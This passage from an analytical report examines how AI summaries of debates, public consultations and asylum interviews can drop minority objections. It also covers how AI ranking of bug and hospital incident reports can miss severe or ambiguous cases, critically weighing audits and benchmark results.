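| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.28 |
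| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 → 0.26 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.09 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 summarized in a single pass, it reflected the opening speech more than twice as well as one from the middle. The small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the middle speakers entirely. GPT-5 was much more even, which is consistent with the lack of an order effect for a smaller model from the same family in DeliberationBank. People who speak in the middle can hold any opinion, so this is not a bias against minority views as such. But if only one member objects to a proposal and speaks halfway through, the objection is unlikely to reach the summary.

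In the staged version, the model summarised each speech on its own. It then wrote four separate summaries of all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and merged those into one. This made coverage more even, though with GPT-5 and the Claude models some of the improvement came from covering the first speakers less. When the two small models skipped the four summaries and merged the speech summaries directly, they favoured the last speakers even more than before. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias.

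Summarising in stages did not remove the differences between parties. The Claude models' summaries covered left-of-centre parties more completely than others. Phi-4 showed the same tilt, but only in its staged summaries, because its other summaries left out too many speakers for any difference to show. Cunningham and colleagues traced the tilt mainly to how much of each speech the summaries kept, so the other parties' views were omitted more than distorted. Being in a minority was not the deciding factor here either, since the largest group in the Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party, did not get the better coverage.

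Speakers of languages with less text online also tended to fare worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. The models may not have caused all of this difference, because the translations may have lost information and the software that compares reconstructions with speeches has weaknesses in those languages.

### When a contested proposal looks popular

A summary can include an opponent and still leave out most of the opposition. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) looked for this in summaries that Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku wrote of two debates.

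Their method scores the strength of each proposal from 0 to 1, based on the arguments for and against it. A proposal starts at 0.5 and each argument at 0.2. When several arguments support a proposal, each one closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so two have a combined strength of 0.36 and three have 0.49. Opposing arguments combine in the same way. The proposal's score then moves up or down by half the difference between the two totals. With three arguments for it and one against, it ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.49 − 0.20), or about 0.64. Arguments can also support or attack one another, which moves some proposals much further from 0.5.

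Seven proposals in one of the debates had strengths of 0.47 to 0.60 in the original speeches, so they were closely contested. The same proposals had strengths of 0.82 to 1.00 in Haiku's summary, as if hardly anyone had objected, and 0.52 to 0.90 in Sonnet's. On a proposal to continue a programme for better regulation, Haiku's summary contained three supporting arguments and one objection, while Sonnet's contained five supporting arguments and six objections. Both summaries of that debate scored 0.84 on a standard similarity measure, so the measure would not have revealed the difference.

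The strengths depend on an AI model to decide which sentences support or attack which proposals, and the model makes mistakes. In a test, it matched the experts' labels 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another on about 77% of pairs. Some of the labels look doubtful. For example, one member's complaint that governments hesitate over energy policy counted as an attack on the regulation programme.

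Sonnet, the larger model, does better on a simple count of arguments. On average, 53% of the relevant arguments favoured a given proposal in one debate and 50% in the other. Sonnet's summaries came close, at 52% in both, while Haiku's leaned towards approval, at 58% and 65%. This evidence is thin because it comes from only two debates.

### Tests in which minorities did better

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, gives dissenters a chance to respond. It drafts statements of common ground from a group's opinions, predicts how much members would agree with each draft, and uses a voting rule to choose one. Members can then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

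Tessler and colleagues calculated which mixture of the members' opinions came closest in meaning to the winning statement, to find out whose opinions had shaped it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that people on the minority side tended to have "non-negligible weight" in that mixture. This is evidence that AI summaries don't simply repeat the majority's opinions, though the minority's weight could still be less than its fair share.

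*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI statements. But it adds that approval is not enough, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that the revised statements included minority critiques, but support still tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones. This need not be a fault, because people may change their minds for good reasons after reading both sides. But an overseer who sees only the final level of support could underestimate the initial disagreement.

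AI has also done well against human moderators at choosing questions. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) examines events at which members of the public propose questions for a panel of experts, who have time to answer only a few. Questions written by language models generally represented the participants better than those the moderators picked. In some cases, software that chose from the participants' own questions did better still.

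The measure behind this result protects groups, not individuals. If 200 people share ten questions, any 20 of them who want much the same thing deserve one. A set of questions that just meets this standard scores 1, and a lower score means that it also protects smaller groups, such as groups of ten at 0.5. De and colleagues also had software pick the best possible sets, and the lowest score across 12 events was about 0.2, which would protect groups of four in this example. The score would have to be 0.05 to guarantee a place for a question that only one person cares about.

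## What happened when governments let AI summarise what people told them?

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public about AI, used AI to help summarise the answers, and published the answers themselves. This let outsiders compare what people wrote with what the government reported, which is rarely possible. The comparisons suggest that the official summary reflected some groups of critics poorly, although the most striking numbers from the first audit are weaker evidence than they seem.

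### Canada's AI strategy consultation

The consultation asked the public 26 questions over 30 days, under eight headings such as research, security and public trust. More than 11,300 people sent in over 64,600 responses, according to *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official report from the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports.

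Staff ran the responses through SimpleSurvey, a program that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment. They also built a pipeline from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes, and people reviewed the results at several stages. Staff then drafted the report partly from the pipeline's output, paraphrasing some passages and copying others.

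The department did consider minority views, and outside researchers suggested a way of using the task force reports to refine what ISED calls "the search for meaningful minority opinions". But its stated target was to put at least 90% of responses in the right category, which a pipeline could meet while misplacing up to 6,460 of the 64,600. Random errors would hardly change the list of themes, but if the errors fell mostly on unusual responses, a minority view could disappear even though the pipeline met its target. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost complained in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the department had not disclosed its prompts, its classification criteria or how its reviewers worked, so nobody outside can tell which kind of error was more common.

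The finished report describes "strong skepticism toward generative AI", warnings of an AI bubble, and a public divided between optimism and doubt. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a short web page about the same consultation, condenses the findings further. It lists risks to address, including bias and job losses, but omits the division and the depth of the scepticism, so someone who read only the web page would not learn that many respondents doubted the whole enterprise.

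The report also gives no numbers for the views it describes. In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit tried to supply some by counting keywords. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The method is crude because it counts the word "ethical" towards harms whatever the writer meant. Some people were probably just echoing a government question about how to keep research "ethically grounded". Still, the near tie fits the report's remark about a divided public, which readers could easily miss among its long lists of recommendations.

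In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa noticed that calls for regulation were similarly weakened within the report. They recur throughout the body, but the conclusion mentions "regulatory clarity" and describes a general consensus on standards, audits and AI literacy. Scassa slightly overstates the contrast, since the conclusion's passage on security keeps a demand for strict liability laws.

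Nobody has shown that the lost objections would have changed the government's plans. In ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the minister presents the strategy as the "pragmatic and prudent approach" that Canadians had asked for. It also reports that 36% of Canadians think AI is harmful to society and 34% think it is good, so ministers knew about the public's doubts from other evidence, whatever the consultation summary left out.

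### How the audit measured coverage

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) audited two of the eight topic summaries, those on education and skills and on safe AI and public trust. The audit joined each person's answers on a topic into a single text, then removed texts that were in French, shorter than five words, off topic or nearly identical to another. That left 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust, from 2,861 people, or about a quarter of those who took part. The audit therefore did not examine how the summaries treated people who answered in French.

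Each official summary had six sentences. Software converted every text and every sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relationship. A person's coverage is the highest similarity between their text and any of the six sentences:

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

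Here eᵢ is the list of numbers for person i's text, and sⱼ is the list for sentence j of the summary. If a teacher's text has similarities of 0.31, 0.42, 0.38, 0.66, 0.29 and 0.40 with the summary's six sentences, the teacher's coverage is 0.66, the highest of the six.

Mahajan counted a person as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread) below the average for that topic. By this rule, the summaries excluded 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust.

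To provide a comparison for the official summaries, Mahajan created 2,000 mock summaries for each topic, each consisting of six people's texts picked at random, and scored them in the same way. Average coverage was 9.1% lower for the official education summary than for the mock ones, and 8.0% lower for the trust summary.

Finally, software sorted the texts into clusters with similar content, nine on education and seven on trust. In the education cluster of texts criticising classroom technology, 78.6% of people fell below the coverage cutoff, as did 88.1% in the trust cluster of texts expressing distrust of oversight. But scepticism did not always lead to low coverage. In one other sceptical cluster, only 0.7% fell below the cutoff. Both official summaries contain a sentence about people's worries, which a sceptical response could easily have matched.

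### A cutoff that always excludes someone

We can learn very little from the overall exclusion rates, because if coverage scores follow any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of them will lie more than one standard deviation below the average. Mahajan's results with other cutoffs are also fairly close to what a bell curve would give.

| Cutoff below the average | Bell curve | Education | Trust |
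|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| One standard deviation | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Two standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

Because the cutoff moves with the average, a much better summary could leave the exclusion rate unchanged. If a rewrite raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the average and the cutoff would both rise by 0.2, and the same people would still count as excluded. A summary of a different consultation might also exclude about 16%. The only hint of something unusual in the table is at the bottom right, where twice as many people as expected are very far below the average on trust.

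The differences between clusters are much better evidence. If coverage were unrelated to what people thought, roughly 16% of each cluster would fall below the line, apart from chance variation. Instead, 88% of one cluster did, and 0.7% of another. The ranking of the clusters also stayed the same at every cutoff, and two other programs for converting text into numbers put the same clusters at a disadvantage.

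The verdicts on individual people are less stable. The other two programs agreed with the first on whether a person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases, but much of that agreement comes from the majority of people, whom none of the programs exclude. If each program excludes 16% of people, switching programs would reverse the verdict for between about a quarter and two-fifths of those the first one had excluded. An official could use the scores to decide which groups of letters to reread, but should not tell a particular citizen that the summary had ignored them.

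Similarity also tracks topic better than stance. "Schools should teach every child to use AI" and "Schools should keep AI away from every child" are about the same subject and share most of their words, so a summary containing the first could give good coverage to someone who wrote the second. The measure can therefore miss the kind of loss that an overseer most needs to know about. It can also indicate a loss where there is none. Mahajan gives the example of a summary that turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement", which lowers the similarity although it keeps the point in a general form. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as grounds for investigation, not proof of exclusion.

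The official text supports the audit on the two worst-covered clusters. The trust summary calls oversight bodies essential and reports demands for strict regulation, but none of its six sentences mentions people who don't trust the overseers. The education summary recommends AI teaching from kindergarten onwards. It lists "cognitive dependency" among the concerns, but never mentions people who want less technology in schools.

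It is harder to establish why these people scored badly. Mahajan attributes the pattern to a structural property of AI summarisation, but there is no human-written summary of the same responses for comparison, and officials helped produce the published summary. The questions may be partly responsible. The government asked how Canada could build trust in AI and improve AI literacy, so anyone who rejected those goals was answering a different question. A human official who organised the summary around the government's questions might have left out the same people.

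Mahajan also found that, after adjusting for other features of the text, the shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower on coverage, while assertive responses scored about 0.02 higher. Hedged responses scored slightly higher, by 0.003 on education and 0.014 on trust, which doesn't support the idea that tentative wording makes an objection more likely to disappear. Unusual content was the strongest predictor of low coverage, but that result is partly circular because the audit calculated both unusualness and coverage from the same lists of numbers.

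People with low coverage on one topic were also more likely to have low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both, 154 fell below the cutoff both times, compared with about 54 if the two results had been unrelated. Mahajan attributes this partly to how people write. It could equally be that someone who rejects AI in schools also rejects it everywhere else.

The audit also compares key phrases that Mahajan extracted from the texts and the summaries, but this comparison isn't evidence of bad faith. About 77% of the phrases in the education summary also appeared among the public's phrases, while only 13% of the public's phrases appeared in the summary. Mahajan calls this asymmetry "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But the public's texts yielded 2,272 phrases and the summary yielded 30, so even a fair six-sentence summary would have left out most of the public's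 phrases.

Mahajan also checked whether the summaries softened what people had written, which bears more directly on dissent. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared 20 matching concepts for each topic. It classified five as softened in the education summary and four in the trust summary, mostly where the original expressed urgency, opposition or risk. Its answers were fairly consistent over five runs, but they could still be wrong. It also classified one sentence in the education summary as a reversal. According to that sentence, respondents emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the closest responses called for replacing AI training with the humanities. The summary seems to have weakened that demand rather than reversed it.

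### The result that changed

In a revised version of the paper, Mahajan made a fairer comparison, between the official summaries and random text of exactly the same length. The official summaries had higher average coverage than the random text, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the program that converted the text into numbers. The revision did not reproduce the headline result of April 2026, that the summaries did worse than chance.

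Length probably explains much of the change. Six complete responses can contain far more material than six sentences of a government report, so the original mock summaries had more chances to resemble what other people had written. They also had the advantage of being written in the public's own style. The new random text presumably shares that advantage, so the official summaries' higher score is somewhat more impressive.

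Low coverage was still concentrated in responses that criticised educational technology or distrusted technology and its oversight. Several better-covered groups had few or no people below the cutoff.

The revision also tested whether a summary could be better without being longer. Software selected passages from some of the submissions, up to the length of the official summary, and Mahajan scored them against submissions the software hadn't used. Coverage improved both on average and for the worst-served people, so the length limit alone can't explain why the critics scored so poorly. However, software that selects passages for their similarity to what people wrote has an advantage on a test of similarity, and a minister might find a page of extracts harder to use than a summary.

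### What happened to the experts' advice

The department used the same AI methods on the 32 expert reports. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist uploaded all of them to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement, and compared the answers with the official account. He concluded that the government had softened the experts' advice until it looked like agreement.

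Regulation is his strongest example. Some experts wanted it quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The official account describes "widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined regulation but leaves out the dispute.

Geist also reports that some experts thought grants were counterproductive because they shield companies from market discipline, and wanted the government to buy the companies' products instead. The official account recommends better government purchasing but also lists grants among the investments that would help, so it omits the experts' argument that purchasing works better than grants. Geist overstates a third point. He finds no acknowledgement in the official account that Canada's slow pace may be hurting it, but the account includes a milder version of that complaint, listing outdated computer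 systems and "risk-averse purchasing behaviours" as barriers to using AI.

Geist acknowledges that the summaries he used for his comparison came from chatbots, which may have missed things or exaggerated them. He had also specifically asked for disagreements, and a model asked for disagreements will find more conflict than one asked for common themes, even if both read accurately. He didn't count how many experts held each view. Scassa points out that people also slant documents without AI, so we can't tell from his comparison whether a model or an official removed the disagreement. She credits the department with immediately publishing the expert reports and the public's responses, without which neither Geist nor Mahajan could have checked anything.

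### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses AI to summarise one person's account at a time. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, built on an OpenAI model, turns the transcript of an asylum interview into a short document for the caseworker who will decide the claim. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and a single detail, such as the name of the militia that made a threat, may matter more than everything else in the transcript.

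The Home Office tested the tool in 2024, in two eight-week rounds. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. That figure combines false statements with omissions, so the omission rate could be anywhere from close to zero to 9%.

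Decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool. However, caseworkers in the trial never received the summaries that the specialists had rejected, so the trial could not show whether a caseworker would notice that a summary had left out the militia. Even with the summaries that passed, 23% of the 26 survey respondents (about six people) were not fully confident in the information. Some caseworkers also said that the summaries gave no references to the transcript, which makes statements slower to check.

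*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found a higher error rate in the Home Office's later spot checks than in the pilot. The underlying documents show that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22%, compared with 9% in the pilot. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate was probably between 17% and 28%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A stricter definition of failure or a sample of harder cases could explain it, though. Neither figure shows how many summaries left out something that mattered to the claim.

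Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, wants the Home Office to suspend them, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, but the numbers come from the department's own checks. The group also found that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026, after the full launch. If 22% of all summaries were faulty, every 1,000 would include about 220 faulty ones, and specialists would check only three of the 1,000. The department can use checks on that scale to estimate how often the tool fails, but nearly all of the faulty summaries would stay in use.

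The main safeguard is therefore the caseworker. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a record of a parliamentary answer, the minister Alex Norris states that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim. If they do, details missing from the summary are not silently lost, because caseworkers still see them in the evidence. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, which fits that rule. But they saved time by getting through transcripts faster, and nobody has published data on how carefully they read a transcript once they have the summary.

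Outsiders have had much more trouble checking this system than Canada's. The Home Office refused a request for information about how it had evaluated its asylum tools in the pilot. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the UK's information regulator, found that the department was entitled to refuse because the information concerned the formulation of policy and had been provided in confidence. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the borders inspector is considering an investigation and that the Home Office has promised updated evaluations.

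### What the UK has published about Consult

Consult, the government's tool for sorting consultation responses into themes, has better published results. In the government's headline comparison, it agreed with human experts more often than two groups of experts agreed with each other. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*, analysing 30,000 responses by hand takes about 25 analysts three months. Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025) reports an official estimate that AI could save 75,000 staff days a year across government.

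After Consult sorted the more than 50,000 responses to the water industry review, experts spent 22 hours checking its work. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have checked the themes, a sample of responses, or both. They would have noticed a badly named theme but could easily have missed a single response filed under the wrong one.

The published agreement rates would not reveal such a loss either. Suppose five engineers write to the review about the same crack in a dam, and the tool files all five letters under "ageing infrastructure". Five errors in 50,000 would lower its agreement with human experts by 0.01 percentage points. The headline figures combine rare themes with common ones, so the government would have to report Consult's performance on themes that only a handful of people raised to show whether it keeps rare objections.

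PlanAI, a newer government tool, does a similar job for councils that consult residents on local development plans. In *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), by the UK housing ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital, a council that received 3,000 comments from 600 people describes the tool as a powerful aid that works best with quality assurance and cannot replace planning officers. Officers could still read all 3,000 comments themselves. The council's praise is evidence that the tool helped with the work, but it doesn't show whether the tool kept every objection.

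### When the dissent is forged

Sometimes a government should remove objections. In a UK consultation on vaping, officials classed about three quarters of the nearly 120,000 responses as bot-generated, and nearly all of those opposed restrictions. They treated the other 30,000 or so as genuine. If they had counted every response, nearly three quarters would have opposed restrictions even if every real person had supported them.

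Triage layers are vulnerable to this kind of flooding. A layer that often drops a lone objection will almost certainly pass on one that arrives 90,000 times, and a summary that gives each view space in proportion to the number of comments supporting it would be mostly about what the bots said. A nurse who wrote in once about a patient poisoned by vaping liquid would have had to compete with all of those comments for space.

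Removing exact copies is no longer enough, because a language model can word every forgery differently. The Canadian audit filtered out near-duplicates by comparing the words in responses, and removed only two responses per topic. Perhaps few people submitted copies, but the filter would not have caught a campaign that reworded its message each time.

A more aggressive filter will remove some real people's responses. Suppose 3,000 of the 30,000 genuine respondents opposed the restrictions, and a third of them had pasted in paragraphs from a vaping group's website. If the filter classified those 1,000 as bots and removed no other genuine responses, measured opposition among the genuine responses would fall from 10% to about 7%. The triage layer would then be dropping dissent because the real opponents resemble the fake ones.

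The risk is smaller when a filter screens responses by how they arrived, such as hundreds from one address within a minute, and ignores which side they take. Mahajan took a related precaution when removing off-topic responses from the Canadian data. The prompt for borderline cases told the model to keep any response that opposed AI, provided it engaged with the question.

Forgery also matters more when officials are counting how many people oppose a ban than when they are looking for evidence about its effects. A bot's response should not add to the count. But if it cites a real study showing that a similar ban drove smokers back to cigarettes, officials can look up the study, which is just as relevant whoever cited it.

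## When AI ranks incident reports, do the serious ones reach a reviewer?

Most serious reports can reach a reviewer when AI ranks them. In one large test on hospital reports, a model put 77% of the known severe cases in the top 1% of its list, compared with 21% when reports were ranked by the ratings staff gave when filing them. But the known cases were those specialists had already recognised as serious, so if specialists had overlooked a severe case, the test counted the model as correct for overlooking it too.

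### How a cutoff decides what people read

A classifier assigns each report to a category, such as "critical" or "minor". A ranking model gives each report a score, and staff read the reports from the highest score down until they run out of time.

The natural measure for a ranked list is recall at k, the share of all critical reports that appear in the first k places. For a given list, recall depends on how many reports staff read. Suppose a safety office ranks 1,000 reports, and the ten critical ones land in places 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 18, 25, 40, 90 and 600. If staff read the first 20 reports, recall is 60%. It rises to 80% if they read 50 and 90% if they read 100, but they would have to read 600 to find the last critical report.

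Some cutoffs take effect before the model reads anything. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a system for investigating cyberattacks. Its search software returned only the top ten values for each type of log entry. In one case this "silently dropped" the eleventh address the attackers were using to control infected computers. In another, recall rose from 27% to 98% when the researchers let the model read 60,000 characters instead of 20,000. An analyst could easily blame the model for such losses, although it never received the missing material.

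### Bug reports sorted by label

The results in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* depend heavily on how readily each classifier calls a report critical. The researchers trained several models on reports about Eclipse, a program for writing software, and tested them on 2,000 reports split almost evenly among four severity levels. The three strongest models missed 31% to 64% of the critical reports. Llama and Qwen without that training missed 84% and 87%, though some of these may be unreadable answers that the scoring software recorded as "Minor".

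| Trained model | Accuracy over all four levels | Reports labelled critical | Critical reports found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 14% | 36% |
| CodeBERT | 52% | 21% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 33% | 69% |

Qwen found almost twice as many critical reports as Llama, but a team reading every report labelled critical would have more than twice as many to read, because Qwen applied the label more often. Some of Qwen's advantage therefore comes from a looser cutoff. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it is nearly the same for all three models. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) argues that tests should report missed urgent cases separately, since missing one is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

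Labels also give a team little control over how much it reads. With the trained Llama, a team that wants to find more than 36% of the critical reports has to add everything labelled "Major", which catches 95% of them but means reading 57% of the queue. With CodeBERT, adding the "Major" reports catches 84% and means reading 47% of the queue, or an estimated 62% with a more natural mix of severities. A ranked list would let the team stop anywhere in between, but the researchers did not test one.

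These are small models, and the severity labels used to test them are unreliable. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that about half of duplicate bug reports carried different severities, so some apparent misses may be labeling mistakes. The researchers also left out every report marked "normal", the default setting, which covers two thirds of the collection. If someone reported a crash that destroyed data but never changed the default, that report would not have been counted as a miss.

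### The hospital ranking study

*Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used 101,239 reports that staff at a Canadian hospital system filed between January 2017 and March 2025. Specialists had screened the reports and sent a committee 2,675 potentially serious ones. The committee judged 1,037 of those severe, meaning that the patient had died or suffered other substantial harm.

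The researchers trained models on most of the reports and tested them on a held-out fifth. The best model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to rank more severe reports above less severe ones. For comparison, they trained classifiers to predict each report's category, then sorted the reports by the predicted probability of "severe".

In the study's headline result, the ranking model put 83% of severe events in its top 200, while ranking by the severity ratings of the staff who filed the reports put 41% there. Those figures come from the committee-reviewed reports, 39% of which were severe. The test portion of that set held about 535 reports, so a random order would have put about 37% of the severe events in the top 200.

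The full stream is much closer to what a safety office receives. Its test portion held about 20,250 reports, of which about 207 (1%) were severe.

| How the reports were ordered | Severe events in the top 200, committee-reviewed set | Severe events in the top 200, full stream |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 37% | 1% |
| Ratings by the staff who filed them | 41% | 21% |
| Best classifier | 69% | 63% |
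| Best ranking model | 83% | 77% |

The 77% is lower than the headline figure but more impressive, because the top 200 here is only 1% of the reports. The ranking model left about 47 of the 207 severe events below the cutoff, while the staff ratings left about 164. The staff ratings were hardly better than chance on the committee-reviewed set, probably because nearly every report in it had already looked serious to someone.

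A cutoff of 200 is also strict. The committee had reviewed about 535 of every 20,250 reports, so an office with the same capacity could read well past the 200th place and would probably find many of the missing events there. On the full stream, the model's average precision was 0.89. This measure averages the precision at each severe event's place in the ranking. An event ranked thousands of places down adds almost nothing to the average, so no more than about 11% of the severe events can have ranked that low. At least half of the missing 23% must therefore have been much nearer the cutoff.

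The model also seems to work on new reports. When Chen and colleagues trained it on the oldest reports and tested it on the newest fifth, it ranked 81% of severe events in the top 200. The data contained no patient identifiers, so the random split in the main test could have put one report about an incident in the training set and another in the test set, making the second easier to recognise. Splitting by date makes this much less likely.

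But the researchers ranked the whole test set at once. It contained a fifth of the reports, about 20 months' worth. The hospital system receives about 34 reports a day and can't wait that long to rank them. Nobody has yet tested the model on reports as they arrive, or at another hospital.

Ranking by harm can also push down reports that an overseer needs. The study's scale places near misses below events that caused little or no harm. A model that works as intended should therefore rank a near miss with a new pump low, even if that report would have led the hospital to withdraw the pump.

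### When the labels come from the old filter

Specialists never sent 98,564 of the 101,239 reports to the committee. Chen and colleagues counted all of those as not severe, both when training the models on the full stream and when testing them. They say this reflects how the hospital treated the reports and doesn't prove that the reports were harmless.

Suppose the specialists had come to see falls as routine. A patient falls, seems fine, and two days later is found to have bleeding in the brain. Nobody sends the report to the committee, so its label is "not severe". A model trained on many such labels learns to put falls near the bottom. In the test, the model ranks another fall with bleeding in 15,000th place, and the scoring software counts this as correct because that report has the same wrong label. If a better model ranked it 50th, the software would count that as a false alarm.

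Nobody knows how many severe reports the specialists missed, but the effect on recall could be large. Suppose they caught 80%. The test portion would then contain about 259 severe events, of which 207 are labelled correctly. The model's top 200 includes about 160 of those 207. If none of the other 40 reports in the top 200 is severe, true recall is 62%. If all 40 are severe events that the specialists missed, it is 77%. The published data don't show which case is closer to the truth.

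An 80% catch rate may not be pessimistic. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (2012), 30 reviewers judged whether patients had suffered an adverse event. The average reviewer recognised an estimated 65% of the events, and individual estimates ranged from 6% to 93%. Those reviewers had a different task from the Canadian specialists, and the researchers had to infer the true answers from patterns of agreement.

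Chen and colleagues consider the committee-reviewed set the more direct test because experts had labelled every report in it. This set avoids the false "not severe" labels, but it includes only reports that had already passed the specialists' screen. Neither set shows how the model ranks a severe event that the specialists missed.

To find out, experts would have to reread some of the reports that the specialists set aside, as Chen and colleagues suggest. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (2026), Lange, Mardi and colleagues did this for an AI checker that had screened 2,035 conversations between the public and a medical chatbot. Neurologists confirmed critical problems in five of the conversations that the checker had flagged or users had criticised. They then read 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the checker had rated "good" and found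 critical errors in four, all involving wrong information about drugs. At that rate, about 72 of the 1,803 would contain critical errors, though the sample is small and the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 175.

### Moving a model to another hospital

A model trained on one hospital's incident reports may fail on reports from elsewhere. In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise severe radiotherapy incidents, using 7,094 reports from their own department. They then tested the models on reports from an international collection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

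A model's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen severe report above a randomly chosen milder one, and guessing would score 50%. On reports from the home department, an older word-counting method scored 82% and a small language model called BlueBERT scored 81%. On the international reports, the word-counting method scored 42% and BlueBERT scored 56%. Some of the drop may be because the two collections grade severity on different scales. After further training on a few hundred of the international reports, BlueBERT scored 78%.

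Even with the retrained model, a reviewer who read only the top of the list would miss many severe incidents. The international test set had 115 reports, of which 39 were severe. The top 20% of the list contained 18 of these and the top half contained 31, leaving eight in the bottom half. Of the 35 reports between the 20% and 50% marks, 13 (37%) were severe. That is about the same as the 34% in the whole test set, so in that range the ranking was hardly better than picking reports at random.

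To save memory, Beidler and colleagues also gave the language model only the first 150 tokens of each report, which cut off the end of about one in eight international reports. If a radiographer described the set-up first and the patient's burn last, the model might never have received the sentence about the burn.

### Reports with no clear answer

A triage layer also needs to identify the cases it can't settle and pass them to a person. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Minnesota policy that requires hospitals to report 29 kinds of serious event, including deaths from medication errors. The researchers broke the policy into precise conditions and had a language model write 5,074 cases to fit them, using real Japanese incident reports as a guide to style and setting.

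In 3,455 cases, the description contained everything needed for a decision. In another 1,362, it omitted a decisive fact, which the model under test could request. In the other 257, the facts were complete but the policy didn't cover the case or contradicted itself, so the right answer was "uncertain" and a person should decide.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 15 models, at 95.3%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 94.6%. GPT-5 reached 90.2%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 differed much more in recognising uncertain cases, with F1 scores of 79.7 and 12.8 out of 100. Overall accuracy barely reflects this ability because uncertain cases make up only 5% of the test.

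The 257 uncertain cases ended up as follows.

| Model | Marked uncertain (correct) | Marked reportable | Marked non-reportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.5% | 32.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 23.7% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.8% | 40.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5 | 7.8% | 72.4% | 19.8% |

Most of the errors labeled an ambiguous case "reportable". A safety manager would still see such a case, but without the warning that the policy doesn't settle whether it is reportable. Han and colleagues worry that too many such errors would overwhelm staff with false alarms.

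The "non-reportable" column is more worrying for an overseer, because a hospital that trusted those labels might never look at the cases again. GPT-5 put about 51 ambiguous cases there, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 28, and GPT-5.5 about three. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, so a hospital choosing between the top two models by accuracy would have picked the one that labeled more ambiguous cases non-reportable.

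The models also did not always ask for information missing from a report. In one example, a patient's heart stops ten minutes after an injection, and the description doesn't mention whether anyone had known the drug was risky for that patient. The policy makes the event reportable only if staff could have known. GPT-5.5 asked no questions in 16% of the incomplete cases, and GPT-5 asked none in 26%. Three models specialised in medicine asked none in about 99%.

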